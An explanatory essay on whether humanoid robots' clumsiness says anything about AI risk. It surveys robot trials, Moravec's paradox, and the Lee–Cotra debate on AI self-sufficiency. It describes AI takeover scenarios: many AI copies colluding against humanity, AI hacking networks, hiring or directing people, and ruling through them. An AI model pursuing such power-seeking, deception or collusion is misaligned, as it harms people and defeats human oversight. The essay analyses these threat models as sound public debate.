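Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State, told the Associated Press in August that the true test would be robots working autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories. By late 2026 companies were making humanoids in large numbers. Two Chinese firms, AGIBOT and Unitree, each shipped more than 5,000 general-purpose robots in 2025. But most of the large plans for factory work have not yet been carried out.

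Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to put about 25,000 Atlas robots into Hyundai and Kia factories over the next few years (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). The current Atlas is a new machine that can lift 50 kg and change its own battery. It is now learning its job at a centre in Georgia, where human trainers move it by remote control. Hyundai expects it to start sorting parts in 2028 and to assemble them by 2030 (IT之家, 2026, *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂*). The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reported in November that the robot was also going to a semiconductor factory for its first real-world tests there.

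People still outperform humanoid robots in the workplaces that already use them. In car factories, people are faster, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Soft materials are especially hard for robots to handle. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric, where a robot that grips too hard distorts the cloth and one that grips too gently can't pick it up.

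Homes are harder still, because each one is different and nobody has mapped it for the robot. In September 2026 the American company Figure published results from 30 homes that its humanoids had not seen before. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. They succeeded in 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A version that Figure trained without its data on human behaviour succeeded in 9%.

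Those percentages are a better guide to how far robots are from taking over than either the falls or the sprint records, because robots would have to cope with places nobody had prepared for them. A robot that leaves nearly half its chores unfinished is a long way from doing that. Most of the robots at Pomona could not finish eight tasks in an hour, even with a crew of operators and a course they had practised for.

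## Whether clumsy robots say anything about the risks of software AI

Unlike most of the people who joked about the falls, Nick Dalton explained what a robot's trouble with doors had to do with the artificial intelligence that Hawking and Musk had warned about. Dalton's essay appeared on 17 June 2015, eleven days after the Finals, in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. In it, Dalton told worried readers to watch footage of the contest. Dalton did not name IEEE Spectrum's video, but found the footage funny because it "punctures the myth of the supreme power of artificial intelligence."

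### Dalton's argument

Dalton wrote partly to amuse and never set the argument out in steps. In order, they are roughly these:

1. People evolved over millions of years to move around the physical world, so they don't notice how much skill it takes to walk through a door or pick up a power tool.
2. When a machine does something people find hard, such as multiplying 82 by 17, they therefore tend to assume it can do the easy things too.
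3. People can do many different things, so they also assume that a machine that can do one of them can do the others. But researchers usually build a machine to do one thing.
4. At the Finals, some of the world's best robots struggled with tasks that would hardly trouble a seven-year-old.
5. An impressive result in one area therefore does not show that a machine has the all-round ability of a person.
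6. So the fear that machines will take over is "fun, but unrelated to reality."

Dalton miscounted the tasks at the Finals and wrote that only three teams got a robot out of the car, probably confusing them with the three that finished the whole course. These mistakes don't matter much to the argument, since most of the robots did badly.

The bigger problem is the move from step 5 to step 6. Someone who accepts step 5 should stop assuming that a clever machine is good at everything, but still wouldn't know whether the machine could be dangerous. To reach step 6, Dalton also needs the premise that an AI would have to be good at nearly everything, or at least at moving around, before it could do serious harm, and Dalton never argues for that premise.

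Dalton gave two other reasons for calm. One was that experts since the 1960s had always put full artificial intelligence ten or 20 years away. But at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, AI researchers gave a median date of 2045 for human-level AI, 30 years away, and some guessed hundreds of years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*.

The other reason came from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had pointed out that computers had become more powerful but no more reliable, so a conquered human race would only have to wait for the next system crash. Scientific American used this for the headline of its reprint, although Dalton spent only one sentence on it. A crash normally stops one computer, and companies spread online services across many machines to keep them running when some fail. An AI running in several places could survive crashes in the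 same way. But somebody would still have to replace the broken machines, and this need for human labour is a much better reason for calm than the chance of a crash.

### Moravec's paradox

Dalton's first two steps are a version of Moravec's paradox, though the essay does not name it. In the 1980s Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, observed that computers could match adults at board games and intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual explanation is that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve animals' sight and movement, but very little time to improve abstract reasoning. Walking feels easy because we do not notice the hard work our brains are doing. How hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

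The paradox describes a tendency, and the tasks that are hard for machines have changed as robots have improved. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee said dancing is now fairly easy for robots because it is "just physics". Picking something up without crushing it is still difficult.

Dalton used Moravec's paradox to argue that a machine that is brilliant at arithmetic may be hopeless with a door handle. The same reasoning implies that a clumsy machine may still be brilliant at something else. Dalton wrote that machines "are good at doing different things" from people. If so, watching them fail at something people find easy is very weak evidence of how they will do at programming, finance or persuasion. The paradox even gives some reason to expect machines to overtake people at desk work before physical work.

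Hawking and Musk were warning about what AI might become. The falls show only that no superintelligence was running those robots in June 2015, since it would presumably have helped them avoid falling.

### Acting without a body

The Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter that both men signed, has long complained about pictures of evil robots in articles on AI. On its page about myths, it says that its main concern is intelligence with the wrong goals, which "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection." The institute's *AI FAQ* (2015), from four months after the Finals, gives an example of a wrong goal. Someone tells a machine to reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco at all costs, and the machine, without malice or a robotic body, does so by closing the bridges every morning to keep cars out of the city.

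The institute also says such an AI could affect the world by breaking into computer systems, making money on financial markets, coming up with inventions, or persuading or paying people to do things for it. People already do all of this using a computer, and a fraudster can empty a bank account without meeting its owner. It is harder to say how much power an AI could gain this way.

Holden Karnofsky thinks software AI could gain enough power to defeat humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. Most readers would presumably be worried, even though these people could never set foot on Earth. They could make money, recruit allies here and operate machines by remote control.

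The size of the population matters because Karnofsky does not assume that each AI is cleverer than a person. Developing an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky estimates that the computers a company used to develop the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, a workforce 5-10% as large as the world's working-age population. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about computing costs, and Karnofsky supposes for the sake of argument that the AIs would work together against people.

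Raymond Sheh's research group at Curtin University in Australia, the Intelligent Robots Group, made a related point in the week after the Finals. Sheh had helped develop the challenge in 2012 and 2013. When a columnist at The West Australian joked about terminators, the group replied in *Don’t blame us for the Robot Apocalypse …* that such a disaster "isn't likely to be from walking, humanoid robots, at least not anytime soon." The post is unsigned and ends with a winking face, so it isn't a considered forecast. It also doesn't specify what would cause the disaster instead, so the remark fits military drones as well as it fits software.

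The Future of Life Institute and Karnofsky were making a general argument about AI, and Sheh's group was answering a newspaper column about the contest, so none of them was responding to IEEE Spectrum's video. Brad Templeton did criticize the video, but mainly because it gave people the wrong idea about how fast robots were improving. The general argument still applies to anyone who uses the video to dismiss warnings about AI, as Dalton did with the contest footage.

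### Whether intelligence needs a body

Perhaps a body also matters because an AI can't become a capable agent without one. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao compares the special fear of AI to a fear of ghosts. He accepts that there are ordinary engineering risks, such as trading software that loses billions, but argues that an AI trained on text and pictures from the internet has no coherent experience of a world, and so gives people no reason for any special fear. A robot might have such an experience, because it has a location and a body to look after.

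Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that if powerful AI needs a body, people will sooner or later build AI with bodies. He added that such an AI could probably copy itself into a simulated body, and would then need only computing power to multiply. Rao's requirement would therefore delay the danger without removing it. It would also make falling robots more relevant, since AI could advance only as robots did, but the falls would still support only the reassurance that there is nothing to fear "yet".

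### A test on a computer network

Software without a body has since become very capable in at least one of the areas on the Future of Life Institute's list. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a report on how well OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network. The institute's staff had reviewed the network's security and not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts without human help, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

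Figure's humanoid robots, meanwhile, were still struggling with household chores. The two tests measured different things, so their results can't be compared exactly. But anyone who judged AI in general by the robots' failure to make beds would have badly underestimated its abilities in computer security.

For the test, the institute switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model for attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

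The test also measured only what the model could do when researchers gave it the task, so it is not evidence that the model would attack a network on its own initiative. This limitation matters less for crime, because a criminal who obtained such a model without its safeguards could tell it to attack. It matters a great deal for the kind of takeover Karnofsky describes, in which AIs turn against people of their own accord. An AI that had broken into a company's computers would also still need someone to keep the electricity on.

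### Power, chips and repairs

Lee was already making this last point before the Finals. In 2014 he argued in Vox that machines rely on people for energy, raw materials and repairs, according to Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014). Robots able to maintain all the world's machines, he argued, would be so complicated that they would need other robots to maintain them, and so on without end. Living things avoid this problem because their cells can copy themselves.

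The chain doesn't have to be endless, since robots could repair other robots of the same kind, just as doctors treat other doctors. But no robots can yet do this for a whole economy. Lee returned to the argument in *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*, a post in his newsletter, Understanding AI, writing that few if any robots were agile enough to fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. Controlling the world takes workers, infrastructure and natural resources, which a rogue AI wouldn't have at the start.

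Lee's argument is the best case for thinking that clumsy robots are relevant to the risks of AI. Dalton treated the robots' clumsiness as evidence that AI was not very intelligent, but Lee's argument works even if the AI is extremely intelligent, because it would still need hands.

Lee's readers replied that an AI could hire people. One pointed out that a person can earn money from a remote job and use it to pay people in cities they will never visit, and an AI could do the same. Lee answered that an AI with a trillion dollars that wanted to build an army of robots would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers would realise what they were building, and some would tell the government. If the AI moved to a deserted island, it would first have to build a port and an airport.

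That is a good answer to the idea of a secret robot army, but an AI might not need to build anything. Another reader noted that warehouse workers already follow computer instructions about what to pack, and drivers follow directions from navigation software. An AI that gained control of those systems would be directing people who didn't know anything had changed. Lee said he had trouble seeing how traffic jams could lead to world domination. The reader replied that an AI could do terrible harm without dominating anything, for example by pushing countries closer to nuclear war. Munroe's comic answer about the robot apocalypse had ended with a similar worry.

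This exchange reflects a disagreement about how much intelligence is worth by itself. The Future of Life Institute says that people control tigers because they are smarter, not stronger. But people control tigers with fences and rifles, which took many generations to develop. A commenter on Lee's post makes the same point about the European conquest of the Americas, arguing that the Europeans were no smarter than the people they conquered but arrived with guns.

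In 2025 Lee reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In the review, published in Understanding AI as *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he wrote that a rogue AI would begin with "a massive material disadvantage" compared with governments and large companies. He argued that it could not replace slow real-world experiments with reasoning, and that people could ask other AIs for help against it. Karnofsky had already questioned whether other AIs would help, because they might side with the rogue one.

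Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, accepts a large part of Lee's argument. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defined a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself if every person died. Such a population would need robots, or something like them, to run power stations, mine quartz and make chips. An AI that killed everyone before then would also destroy itself, so a self-interested AI has a strong reason to keep people alive until that point. This wouldn't stop an AI that made a mistake or did not care about its own survival.

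Cotra adds that AI might take control of the world and keep it while people still did essential physical work. Lee agrees that something like this is possible in theory. In their debate, he described a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and get exact instructions through earpieces. He thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, but hoped people would refuse to accept it.

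So robots' lack of skill makes it less likely for now that AI will cause human extinction, but it protects people much less against an AI that rules through other people. It is uncertain how long even the first protection will last. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median forecast is 50 years.

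Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether today's robots are limited more by their software or their hardware. Cotra suspects it is mostly software, in which case better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee stresses hands, batteries and the cost of repairs. He also doubts that an AI could learn everything it needed from textbooks, because much of what chip factory workers know isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge.

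Falls are only a small part of the question. A robot that never fell but needed a new elbow motor every week would still be of little use to an AI trying to survive without people. Cotra would rather know how many people AI depends on. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today, and she would like someone to measure and track the number. If it dropped to a few thousand, an AI might be able to threaten or recruit enough of them. Lee doubts that so few could be enough, because the work is spread around the world and a person needed at a mine in Chile has to be in Chile.

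If AI's dependence on people is a safeguard, better robots will weaken it. One of Lee's readers therefore suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, but admitted that the economic cost would be huge. Companies are spending heavily to build such robots.
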